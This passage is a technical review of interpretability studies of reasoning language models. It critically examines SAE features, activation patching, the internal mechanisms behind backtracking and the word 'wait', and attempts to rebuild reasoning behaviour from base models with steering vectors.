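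They also compared the features with a "dense" direction, the average difference between the activations for the two prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding this direction raised accuracy to 68.4%, nearly as high as steering the single feature did. It had no effect on Qwen3-4B and raised Gemma-3-4B only to 16.2%. The SAE features worked better in those two models, but the comparison doesn't show how random features would perform.

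### Suppressing the features during a chain

To test whether the features matter once a model is reasoning, He and colleagues suppressed 25 of them in Qwen3-4B, both while it read the chain-of-thought prompt and while it wrote its response. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on a logic task. The responses stayed about as long as before, so shorter responses don't explain the drops. However, they did not compare this with suppressing 25 other features that were equally active.

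A limit on response length may also have affected the result. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B's chains averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that most stopped at a 512-token limit. With the features suppressed, its GSM8K responses averaged 479 tokens, up from 421. Some of the extra failures may have been responses that reached the limit before giving an answer.

The same limit could explain why chain-of-thought prompting appeared to lower accuracy on GPQA. Llama-3.3-70B scored 41.9% when it answered directly and 19.7% with a chain of thought, below the 25% expected from guessing. He et al. suggest that GPQA depends little on multi-step reasoning. But when they tested a distilled version of R1 that could write more than 3,500 tokens, it scored 34.3% directly, 41.4% with steering and 42.9% with a chain-of-thought prompt.

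### The most active features

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) selected features by how active they were while a model was reasoning. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in its normal mode and in one that left its reasoning section empty. They trained a separate SAE for each mode, so they could not check whether a feature from one mode was also active in the other. The SAEs were also trained on different amounts of text and with different settings, which could explain some of the reported differences between the modes.

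Their measure, total activation volume, adds up a feature's activation over all tokens. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, a feature active at a strength of 10 on every token has a volume of 10,000, while a feature active at a strength of 50 on only the 20 tokens where the model makes an inference has a volume of 1,000. The first ranks far higher, but it might represent only that the text is mathematical. The measure ranks features higher when they are active throughout a trace, but any single kind of reasoning step usually occurs in only part of it.

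The published figures suggest that this happened. Feature 4416, the most active one in the thinking mode, had a strength, apparently averaged over tokens, of 75.2 on easy problems, 72.8 on medium ones and 73.9 on hard ones. The second feature averaged about 53. Cheng and colleagues report a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 19 for the top 20 features, which is what would result if the other 18 shared the rest of the total. They take the constant strength of feature 4416 as evidence of a stable reasoning pathway. But a feature for mathematical prose, or for being inside the thinking section, would be just as constant.

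They then suppressed each of the three most active features while the model was writing its reasoning.

| Change after suppression | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers such as "wait" and "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Mathematical typesetting, per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Answers still given in a box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Length of output | +454% | +410% | +107% |
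| Different words as a share of all words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share the same features, and that the model writes more to compensate for the disruption. A simpler explanation is that the model got stuck repeating itself. The boxed answer comes at the end, so the model may never reach it. Repetitive prose would also contain fewer formulas per 1,000 tokens. Part of the fall in word variety is due to length, because a longer text reuses more of its words.

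Removing a feature with an average strength of 75 from every token also pushes the activations far from their normal range, which could cause this kind of breakdown whatever the feature represents. Cheng and colleagues do not report a control intervention of the same size or the effect on accuracy. The opposite effects on words like "wait" show that the features are not interchangeable, but they do not show that any of the features carries out a reasoning step.

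### Features that both runs share

Researchers can test directly whether written reasoning uses features of its own by applying the same SAE to runs with and without a chain of thought. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues had five models of up to 9 billion parameters answer four sets of questions, first directly and then after writing a chain of thought. They recorded the activation at the position of the answer in each run, encoded it with the SAE, and called a feature shared if it was active in both runs.

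They subtracted the shared features from the activation in the direct run and measured the drop in the probability of the model's answer:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

The features active in the two runs overlapped by 33% to 75%. Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability almost as much as removing an equal number of the most active features. Removing the same number of random features that were active in only one run had almost no effect. Removing features active only in the direct run also had almost no effect when it changed the activation by the same total amount.

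The results were similar when the researchers removed features in the chain-of-thought run. Removing the features active only after a chain of thought added nothing to the effect of removing the shared ones. So when the models produce an answer, they seem to depend on features they would also use without a chain. This is the most direct evidence in these studies against a separate set of features for written reasoning, though it has three important limits.

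First, the test covers only the position of the answer. If a chain ends "16 − 3 = 13, so the answer is", the subtraction has already happened, and the model can copy the result. Any features it used for the subtraction would have been active at earlier tokens.

Second, Wang and colleagues used only questions on which the direct and chain-of-thought answers agreed. They did this so that the chain's benefit would not distort the comparison, but it excludes every question the model could solve only by writing out the steps. The excluded share can be large. In He and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B solved 24.5% of GSM8K questions directly and 79.3% with a chain. Both answers could be right on at most 24.5% of questions and wrong on at most 20.7%, so they could agree on at most about 45%. If written reasoning has features of its own, they are most likely to matter on the excluded questions.

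The third limit applies to the finding that the other features add nothing. If removing the shared features lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.05, removing more features can lower it by only another 0.05, even if removing them alone would have had a large effect. Removing random sets therefore gives better evidence, because the shared features were still in place and the probability could have fallen much further.

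Wang and colleagues also found that overlap alone is weak evidence of cause. Examples with above-average similarity between the two runs had an above-average Δp 54% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

### Activations from chains that failed

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, April 2026) patched whole activations from the chain of thought itself, instead of SAE features. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B first solved GSM8K problems by writing out a chain of thought. The researchers then copied the activation of a single token in the chain to the last position of a prompt that asked the same question and told the model to give only the number. After the patch, the model could write up to 400 tokens.

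Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain and 8.7% without one. At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, including 205 of the 211 that Llama had answered incorrectly with the original chain. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that even a failed chain often contains enough information to solve the problem.

The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it looks, because they tried a patch for every token at about half of the model's layers. Patching 200 tokens at 16 layers takes 3,200 attempts. If each attempt independently had a one in 1,000 chance of success, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. The share of patches that work is more informative. For failed chains, it averaged 12.6%, with a median of 8.1%. Successful chains generally had a larger share, which might mean they contain more of the solution or just that their problems were easier.

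Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether any disturbance would work as well as the patches. They replaced each of about 65,000 successful patches with a random vector of the same length, and only 20.7% still produced the correct answer. The content of the activation therefore matters, but the useful content might be a tendency to start explaining, as with the feature that made Llama begin with "Let". If so, the model would solve the problem again from the beginning and could get it right on the second attempt.

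Several of their results fit this explanation. Llama answered correctly 62.5% of the time when a patch made it write out full reasoning, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a final answer. Patches from verbs worked more often than patches from the numbers in a calculation. Patches from the first quarter of the chain worked more often than those from later quarters, although the model has calculated least at that point. When the model had enough room to write, it solved 80% of the problems with patches from the best single token position and layer in the first quarter, close to the 84.6% it solved with an ordinary chain. It solved no more than 24% with patches from any single location in the later quarters.

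In one example, five springs each create a jellyfish every second, and the question is how many they create in four hours. In the original chain of thought, the model miscalculated 60 × 60 × 4 as 144,000 and answered 720,000. Patching in the layer 1 activation from the token "jelly" made the model write 5 × 60 × 60 × 4 = 72,000, which is correct. An activation at the first layer holds little more than the token itself and whatever one round of attention has added, so it is very unlikely to have contained the answer.

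A patch from a different problem's chain would help separate the two explanations. If it worked as often, the activation would only need to start the reasoning. If it failed, or led to the other problem's answer, the activation would have to contain information specific to the problem. Responses that contain only a final answer already offer some evidence, because in them the model can't work the problem out again in writing. With patches from the first quarter of the chain, 9.1% of these short answers were correct, about the same as the 8.7% that Llama solved without a patch. With patches from the last quarter, 15.3% were correct. Some of the later activations may therefore contain part of the solution, or the answer itself, which often appears in the chain by then.

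## What makes a reasoning model backtrack and write "wait"

Backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck its work or try another approach, suits interpretability research because it has a visible marker, usually the word "wait", and because many base models almost never write that word. A model might write "wait" because some internal computation has detected a problem in the work so far, or because it has just finished the kind of sentence that "wait" usually followed in its training data. The text looks the same either way, so researchers have to examine what happens inside the model before the word appears.

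### A direction that comes before backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B write reasoning traces for 300 prompts. GPT-4o labelled the sentences in which the model backtracked. The researchers then computed a steering vector by taking a difference of means:

v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation overall)

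If each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 5) before backtracking and (1, 5) overall, v would be (3, 5) − (1, 5) = (2, 0). The subtraction removes whatever the two averages share, such as the effect of all the text being mathematical prose.

When Ward and colleagues added the vector to the model's activations, the model wrote "wait" and "hmm" more often. The vector worked best when it came from layer 10 of 32 and from tokens 8 to 13 positions before the backtracking began. Those tokens are usually at the start of the previous sentence, so the activations already distinguish these passages before the model finishes the sentence that precedes the backtracking.

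They measured backtracking by the share of these two words, which is convenient but imprecise. Without steering, GPT-4o judged that 63% of the sentences containing "wait" involved backtracking. At the highest steering strength they checked, this fell to 48%. The researchers also read sentences that the keyword picked out, and judged that about 83% of them did involve backtracking.

### The same direction in the base model

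A second vector, computed from the base model Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the same traces, made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack, although other researchers have gotten base models to reason by applying steering vectors selectively.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the vectors largely represent the same thing. Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed a direction the base model already had. The base model distinguishes the places where backtracking is likely, and the reasoning model has learned to use that distinction to backtrack.

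The base model was reading traces that the reasoning model had written, so the direction might represent something about the text, such as that a sentence proposes a tentative result, rather than the base model's doubt about its own work. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with a distilled reasoning model and found that the pretrained model's activations already separated self-reflective passages from others, even though it rarely wrote such passages itself. This supports the more modest claim that such distinctions exist before reasoning training.

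The word "wait" itself usually comes from training data. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) counted it in 120 models and training checkpoints. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that almost never wrote "wait", accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models started using the word after developers trained them on reasoning traces. When reinforcement learning makes "wait" more common, as DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, the base model may already have been using it.

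Kou and colleagues also taught a small model to write "wait" by training it on 512 traces whose sentences opened with the word, then applied their own form of reinforcement learning. The model went from writing "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens to not writing it once in about three million tokens, while its accuracy in mathematics rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The frequency of the word is therefore a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

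### What the direction leaves unexplained

A vector could raise the frequency of "wait" just by increasing that word's score at the output. Ward and colleagues tested this by multiplying their vectors by the matrix that converts activations into word scores. The layer 10 vector from the base model did not noticeably raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they steered the model less effectively. The layer 10 vector must therefore work through later computation in the reasoning model, unlike the last-layer steering discussed earlier.

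However, the direction is a poor predictor of backtracking. It is active across most of a trace, and the researchers found that the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive and sometimes didn't when it was active. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. The researchers suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

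They compared the vector with several other interventions, including vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem, and it raised the frequency of "wait" clearly more than any of them. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often while the text stayed coherent. Noise might disrupt the model's work in a way that later layers detect as an error, or it might simply make a common word more likely. They left this question for future work. They also did not test whether the model still backtracks when the vector's direction is removed, so they have evidence that the direction can cause backtracking but not that the model needs it to backtrack.

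In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) searched for individual features in the same distilled model. They trained a crosscoder on the distilled model and its base model. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activations of two models with one shared dictionary. For each of its 32,768 features, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if the feature were set to zero. A feature that raised the probability from 0.22 to 0.30 would score +0.08. They kept the 50 features that promoted "wait" most and the 50 that suppressed it most, then steered the model with each one on a single prompt about three primes that add up to 100. Many promoting features produced only "wait wait wait". Some suppressing features had more varied effects, such as making the model return to its first approach, express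 uncertainty or conclude.

These effects are suggestive, but the interventions were very strong. At the highest setting, the added vector was one and a half times as long as the activation. Troitskii and colleagues also steered with four of the features on 100 MATH-500 problems, of which the unsteered model had solved 81. The model solved 84, 81 and 79 with the three suppressing features, and 61 with the promoting feature. All four made the answers longer, by 21% to 45%. More text and more hesitation did not make the model more accurate here. The study shows that features active just before "wait" can change what follows, but it does not trace how those features depend on earlier ones, which Troitskii and colleagues describe as an open problem.

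### Isolating what reasoning training changed

Ward took part in a later study that did trace those dependencies. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, wanted to study only the changes that reasoning training makes to a model's MLP layers. They kept the base model's MLP layer and trained a small transcoder beside it to supply the difference. For an activation h entering a layer, their combined model computes

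h′ = h + Attention_reasoning(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP_base(h′) + T(h′)

T(x) = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

The transcoder adapter, T, needs to produce only the difference between the reasoning model's MLP output and the base model's. If the base model's MLP layer outputs (1, 2) for some input and the reasoning model's outputs (1.5, 2), the adapter needs to produce (0.5, 0). If the two outputs are the same, it needs to produce nothing. Because training changes most of the computation only slightly, the adapter needs far fewer active features than a transcoder that imitates a whole MLP layer. Every feature in it also corresponds to something that training changed, which is not true of an ordinary SAE.

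Hu and colleagues trained the adapters with four kinds of loss:

- **Output loss:** the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token. It is zero when they assign the same probability to every token and grows as they diverge.
- **Activation loss:** the squared distance between the two models' activations at each layer, divided by the squared length of the reasoning model's activation.
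- **Bridging loss:** the error in the final prediction when an activation from one model passes through the remaining layers of the other. This discourages later adapters from merely correcting the mistakes of earlier ones.
- **Sparsity loss:** the same kind of penalty on feature strengths that an SAE uses, with each strength multiplied by the length of the feature's output direction.

The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The adapter had 8,192 features at each of 28 layers, or about 229,000 in total. The researchers trained it on 50,000 traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B.

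To measure how much of the reasoning model's behaviour came from its attention layers, which the adapters do not describe, they also built a comparison model with the reasoning model's attention layers, the base model's MLP layers and no adapters. Its most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the base model. Adding adapters reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how sparse the adapters were. Training the MLP layers directly on the reasoning model's predictions reached 8.5%, so even quite sparse adapters came close to what was possible with this method.

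The difference in written answers was larger. Averaged over four benchmarks, the comparison model wrote about 1,200 tokens per answer and scored 29.4%, while the model with the adapter used in the analysis wrote about 7,200 and scored 55.2%. Most of the behaviour people associate with reasoning models therefore depends on changes to the MLP layers, at least when the new attention layers are already in place.

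### Most of the changes look like ordinary language and technical content

The language model GPT-5-mini classified the adapter's features using the passages that activated them most and the words they promoted. It put about 48% in general language, such as punctuation and common words, and 37% in technical content from mathematics, science and code. Only about 9% seemed related to the distinctive behaviour of reasoning models. Some of these promoted words such as "wait", while others responded to particular phrases or to stages of reasoning, such as reconsidering an assumption.

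These categories don't separate reasoning from everything else. GPT-5-mini was instructed to reserve the reasoning category for behaviour such as hedging, self-correction and comments on the work. Words like "therefore" counted as language, and mathematical notation and set-up phrases like "let x be" counted as technical content. GPT-5-mini would probably have labelled a feature that helped carry out an algebraic step as technical. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the label "reasoning feature" does not mean a feature is causally important for genuine reasoning.

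They tested each category by adding it to a small group of features that the model needed to write coherently, and separately by removing it from the full adapter, generating new answers each time. The small group alone scored 46.5%, with answers of about 1,500 tokens. The table shows the change in average accuracy (percentage points) and average length (tokens).

| Class | Number of features | Accuracy when added | Length when added | Accuracy when removed | Length when removed |
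|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-related | 16,200 | +3.1 | +2,729 | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Technical content | 64,500 | +1.3 | +283 | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | 84,700 | +2.0 | +898 | −2.7 | −2,240 |

The abstract reports that the features unrelated to reasoning "disproportionately affect benchmark performance rather than response length". This is true as a ratio. Removing the technical features shortened answers by about 700 tokens for each point of accuracy lost, compared with about 1,500 for the reasoning-related features. But the reasoning-related class, though by far the smallest, also had the largest effect on accuracy in both experiments. The differences in accuracy between the classes are small, and 2.9 is hardly distinguishable from 2.7, but the results do not support the idea that reasoning-related features affect only style while the others provide the ability.

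The group of features needed for coherence has only 811 members, and most of the passages that activate them most strongly are at fixed positions in the formatting around the user's question. Adding these features to the comparison model raised its average score from 29.4% to 46.5%, about two-thirds of the total gain from the adapter, with little increase in answer length. Much of that gain may come from preventing breakdowns, since nearly a third of the comparison model's answers had degenerated into repetition. A large gain on a reasoning benchmark can evidently come from features unrelated to any particular reasoning step.

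### Tracing one "Wait"

Hu and colleagues built an attribution graph for a problem from the 2025 AIME to see how the model comes to write "wait". The task is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the first divides the second exactly when b + 7 divides 56. The only such bases greater than 9 are 21 and 49, which add up to 70.

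After about 1,100 tokens of reasoning, the model stated this answer, and the most likely next token was "Wait". If an internal check had prompted the word, the graph might show a path to it from the number 70, or from the earlier calculations, through features that compare or verify results.

The graph showed a simpler mechanism, in which the largest contributions to "Wait" came from adapter features that directly promote hesitation words, called hesitation output features. These received very little input from other adapter features, and most of that came from features on the prompt's formatting, called template features. The rest of their input came from the tokens in the text through the base model's own layers. Earlier hesitation words in the trace also contributed directly to the prediction, which fits the general tendency of language models to repeat patterns.

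"70" did not contribute meaningfully, and no adapter feature appeared to check the answer or express uncertainty. The researchers found similar graphs for "Wait" in the middle of a calculation and after the model detected a typo in the prompt. They conclude that the changes from reasoning training trigger hesitation reflexively, using representations the base model already had. This agrees with the earlier finding that a direction from the base model could make the reasoning model backtrack.

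A graph for a wrong answer would have been a stronger test. The answer of 70 was correct, so a checking process would have found no error, and the model might still have written "Wait" out of habit. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between uses of "Wait" that come before the probability of the answer jumps, while the model is still exploring, and those that come afterwards, when it has a solution and is double-checking. The "Wait" after 70 looks like the second use, and the first could have different causes.

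### Removing and adding the hesitation features

The graph covers one prompt, so Hu and colleagues searched the whole adapter for features of these two types. They counted a feature as a hesitation output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promoted most, which gave 4,812 features. They counted a feature as a template feature if at least 80% of its top examples fell at one fixed position in the prompt's formatting, which gave the 811 mentioned above. Together, the 5,623 features make up about 2.5% of the adapter.

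They removed both groups of features from the full adapter to test whether the features were necessary. They then added both groups to the comparison model, which had no other adapter features, to test whether the features were sufficient.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without either group | 0.5 |
| Comparison model with template features | 0.2 |
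| Comparison model with hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Comparison model with both groups | 5.5 |

Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the features, because removing thousands of features that promote "wait" and similar words should make "wait" less common. The interaction between the groups is more informative. Separately, they produced rates of 0.2 and 1.5, but together they restored the full rate, as expected from the graph, and about three-quarters of the full answer length. Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects, although random features may rarely be active at the points where a model hesitates.

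Removing the two groups cut the length of answers by more than half. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the average fell from about 7,200 tokens to 3,200. Accuracy did not fall on AMC23, MATH-500 or GPQA Diamond, but on the 2025 AIME it fell from 26% to 20%, or from about 78 correct attempts to 60, with ten attempts at each of the 30 problems. The extra hesitation seems to have been unnecessary on most problems, but some of it may have helped the model find or correct an answer on the hardest set.

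This qualifies the results for the whole class of reasoning-related features. Losing six points on one of four benchmarks lowers the average by 1.5 points, whereas removing the class lowered it by 2.9. The difference could be chance, or the class may contain features that improve accuracy in some way other than producing hesitation words. The published experiments don't identify any such features.

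The adapter only approximates the reasoning model, so the researchers also tested the features in the reasoning model itself. They subtracted half of the selected features' output, because subtracting all of it made the text incoherent. Answers again became shorter, but accuracy fell somewhat more than before. This supports the claim that the circuit exists in the reasoning model, although the intervention was cruder. The circuit describes how the model produces hesitation, but it does not include changes in attention, and the researchers traced it only in one fairly small, distilled model.

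### Whether the base model's layers do the checking

The graph treats the base model as a medium through which tokens and adapter features affect one another. It shows how much a token contributes to a later feature, but not what the base model's layers computed in between. Hu and colleagues therefore leave open whether those layers already do some kind of verification or track uncertainty. A check that compared 70 with the preceding work should have left some trace of "70" in the graph, but a more general signal based on how the whole solution had gone might not have left one.

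Kou and colleagues provide evidence that at least one model, the open model OLMo-3, is more likely to write "wait" after an error. They gave versions of the model pairs of partial solutions that were identical except for one arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The base version wrote it after 47.1% of the solutions with the mistake and 19.9% of those without. After reinforcement learning, the rates rose to 73.7% and 25.4%.

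If the model wrote "wait" only because it had finished a certain kind of sentence, the two rates should have been about equal. But a "wait" is weak evidence of a mistake. Suppose that one step in ten contains an error. In 100 steps, the trained model would write "wait" after about 7 of the 10 errors and about 23 of the 90 correct steps, so only about a quarter of its "waits" would follow a mistake. A model that often responds to errors can therefore still write "wait" after a correct answer. The base version of OLMo-3 was already trained on reasoning traces during the middle stage of its training, so its result does not show that ordinary pretraining is enough to produce this sensitivity to errors.

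*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) identifies a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that influences backtracking. The direction comes from conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. It is the average activation just after the text satisfied the rule minus the average just before. On AIME problems, activity along this direction dropped sharply right before the model backtracked. Steering towards the low end increased backtracking, and steering towards the high end reduced it. Because the direction came from a guessing game and not from examples of backtracking, it is unlikely to be just a feature for the words that accompany backtracking.

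Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, derived confidence directions from models' ratings of their own answers. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Each time a reasoning trace proposed an answer, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the probabilities of the digits. They then subtracted the average activation for low-confidence proposals from the average for high-confidence ones.

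Adding this confidence direction at the end of a proposal lowered the probability that the next token would be a word like "wait" by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. A second direction, derived from the difference between final answers and those the model went on to question, had about as much effect on backtracking but changed stated confidence much less. Stated confidence differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points between the second direction's two extremes, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03.

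This asymmetry is consistent with confidence influencing a later stage that produces the words. The confidence direction is associated with words such as "flawless" and "questionable", while the second direction is associated with "However" and "But", much like the hesitation output features in the smaller Qwen model. The two sets of results come from models of different sizes and from different methods, so they can't simply be combined into one circuit. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues also caution that steering with a direction does not show that a model normally uses it to the same extent. In one of their three models, activity along the confidence direction did not correlate with whether the model then accepted its answer, although it did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word.

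Even a real confidence signal need not lead to useful checking. About 87% of the traces in that study contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed answers about eight times per trace on average, so most of the rechecking produced the same answer again. Some traces ended with a statement that the model had spent a lot of time and would settle for its current answer, so low confidence does not always prevent a model from stopping.

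In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a closer connection between backtracking and changes of mind in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to read the model's eventual answer from its activations during the trace. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed large shifts between answers. This suggests that these behaviours accompany real uncertainty, but the comparison is between whole responses, and a response can contain one real change of mind and many routine uses of "wait".

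An error signal can also exist without a written chain of thought. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer factual questions directly and examined the activation at the line break after each answer. A probe on this activation predicted better than the model's stated confidence whether the model would later call its answer wrong. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, patching in this activation could restore error detection. They suggest that reasoning models may use the same signal to trigger backtracking, but they did not test this in a reasoning trace.

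Researchers have traced a complete checking process in a small model trained on one number puzzle, but not in the distilled models that write "wait" in general mathematics. The best-supported account of those models is that reasoning training adds features that produce the word, and that these features respond to representations that come mostly from the base model. Experiments with errors and confidence make it likely that some of those representations carry information about how well the reasoning is going. No one has yet traced that information from a particular mistake, through the base model's layers, to the features that produce "wait" and then to a corrected conclusion.

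## Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

A base model that already distinguishes the places where a reasoning model would backtrack may only need help acting on that distinction. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They left the base model's weights unchanged and added directions for a few named kinds of reasoning step, with a rule for when to use each. This recovered about 76% of the reasoning model's advantage over the base model for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for distilled models.

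They call types of reasoning step, such as backtracking or recalling a formula, "mechanisms". "Reasoning behaviours" is more accurate, because the labels describe what a sentence does in a trace, not how the model computes it.

### Sorting sentences into a few categories

To find the behaviours, the researchers had each reasoning model answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Each model's traces contained about 430,000 sentences. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a Top-K SAE on these averages instead of on individual tokens. They set K = 3 and used only 5 to 15 features, compared with 65,536 in the ReasonScore SAE. With so few features, the SAE can't have one for every stock phrase, so it has to group sentences broadly.

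A language model named each category after reading example sentences. The ten categories for one 7-billion-parameter model include "Recalling Standard Equations", "Listing Given Data" and "Conclusion Statements", but some follow subject or layout instead, such as "Issue Spotting", which collects legal analysis, and "Outline Headings". A person who named 15 categories without seeing the language model's labels agreed with it fully on eight and partly on six. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject ("Calculate physical properties"), while the language model named the role in the reasoning ("Applying Known Formulas"). Venhoff and colleagues prefer labels that name the role, but the examples evidently fit both kinds.

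To check whether the categories depended on chance, the researchers trained a 15-feature SAE five times with different random seeds. On average, 93.3% of the features in one run had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% for large SAEs. But they also report that directions within the same dictionary often had cosine similarities near 1. If unrelated categories are that similar, features can easily pass 0.7 without being true counterparts, so the result should be compared with the similarity between mismatched categories.

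### One token through the hybrid model

The researchers next learned a vector for each category for use in the base model. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's answers to 9,794 questions. Wherever the base model's most likely next token differed from the one the reasoning model wrote, they recorded the position and the category most active in the reasoning model there. They then adjusted the category vectors, and a small network that sets their strength, to make the reasoning model's token more likely.

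The hybrid model combines these parts while it writes an answer. It steers only where the two models disagree about the next token:

new activation = h + α · V_c

Here h is the base model's activation, V_c is the vector for category c, and α is the strength that the network computes from h.

Suppose the hybrid has written "She has 5 apples and buys 3 more." The base model would continue with "The", while the reasoning model would continue with "So". Because these tokens differ, the SAE encodes the reasoning model's activation, returning a strength of 0.3 for "Listing Given Data" and 1.8 for "Performing Calculation Steps". The hybrid therefore picks the calculation vector. If h is (1, 2), the vector is (0.5, −1) and the network returns α = 2, the new activation is (1, 2) + 2 × (0.5, −1) = (2, 0). The base model's remaining layers process this activation, and the model writes whichever token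 is now most likely, which may not be "So". Both models then process the longer text, and if they predict the same next token, the base model continues without steering.

### How much of the gap returned

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

A base model that scores 40%, a hybrid that scores 70% and a reasoning model that scores 80% give 30/40, or 75%.

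The researchers tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. Four of the reasoning models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone and ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four are distilled versions of R1, and one, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. The Open-Reasoner-Zero hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap while steering 5% to 12% of tokens. The distilled hybrids steered 12% to 24% of tokens and recovered far less. The published figure for them is 11%, but this may include QwQ-32B, because the four distilled pairs alone average nearer 8.5%. The table shows what the hybrids steered towards on MATH-500.

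| Reasoning model | Training | Tokens steered | Most common categories, with their share of the steered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.9% | Stepwise Analysis (29%), Performing Calculation Steps (25%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 12.2% | Performing Calculations (37%), Numeric Calculation Steps (12%) |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 22.7% | Arithmetic Computation Steps (27%), Meta-Cognitive Check-ins (18%) |
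| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 12.5% | Restating the Question (23%), Calculation step (19%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 12.9% | Problem Restatement (82%), Metacognitive Markers (17%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 23.4% | Evaluating Expressions (41%), Problem Framing (22%) |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours the base model already has, while distillation adds new ones. As further evidence, they report that the category vectors predicted the reasoning model's tokens far better for the models trained only with reinforcement learning.

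### What the first version claimed

The first version, from October 2025, concluded more broadly that reasoning models in general learn when to use existing abilities, and suggested that distillation might work the same way. The table shows the first version's results on MATH-500.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
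| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The researchers had suspected that the method worked poorly on small models. The revision added the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, and their high average makes size a less likely explanation. It also reclassified QwQ-32B, the source of the headline 91% figure. An earlier ICML abstract counted QwQ-32B among five models trained by reinforcement learning, while the revised abstract lists it separately as mixed.

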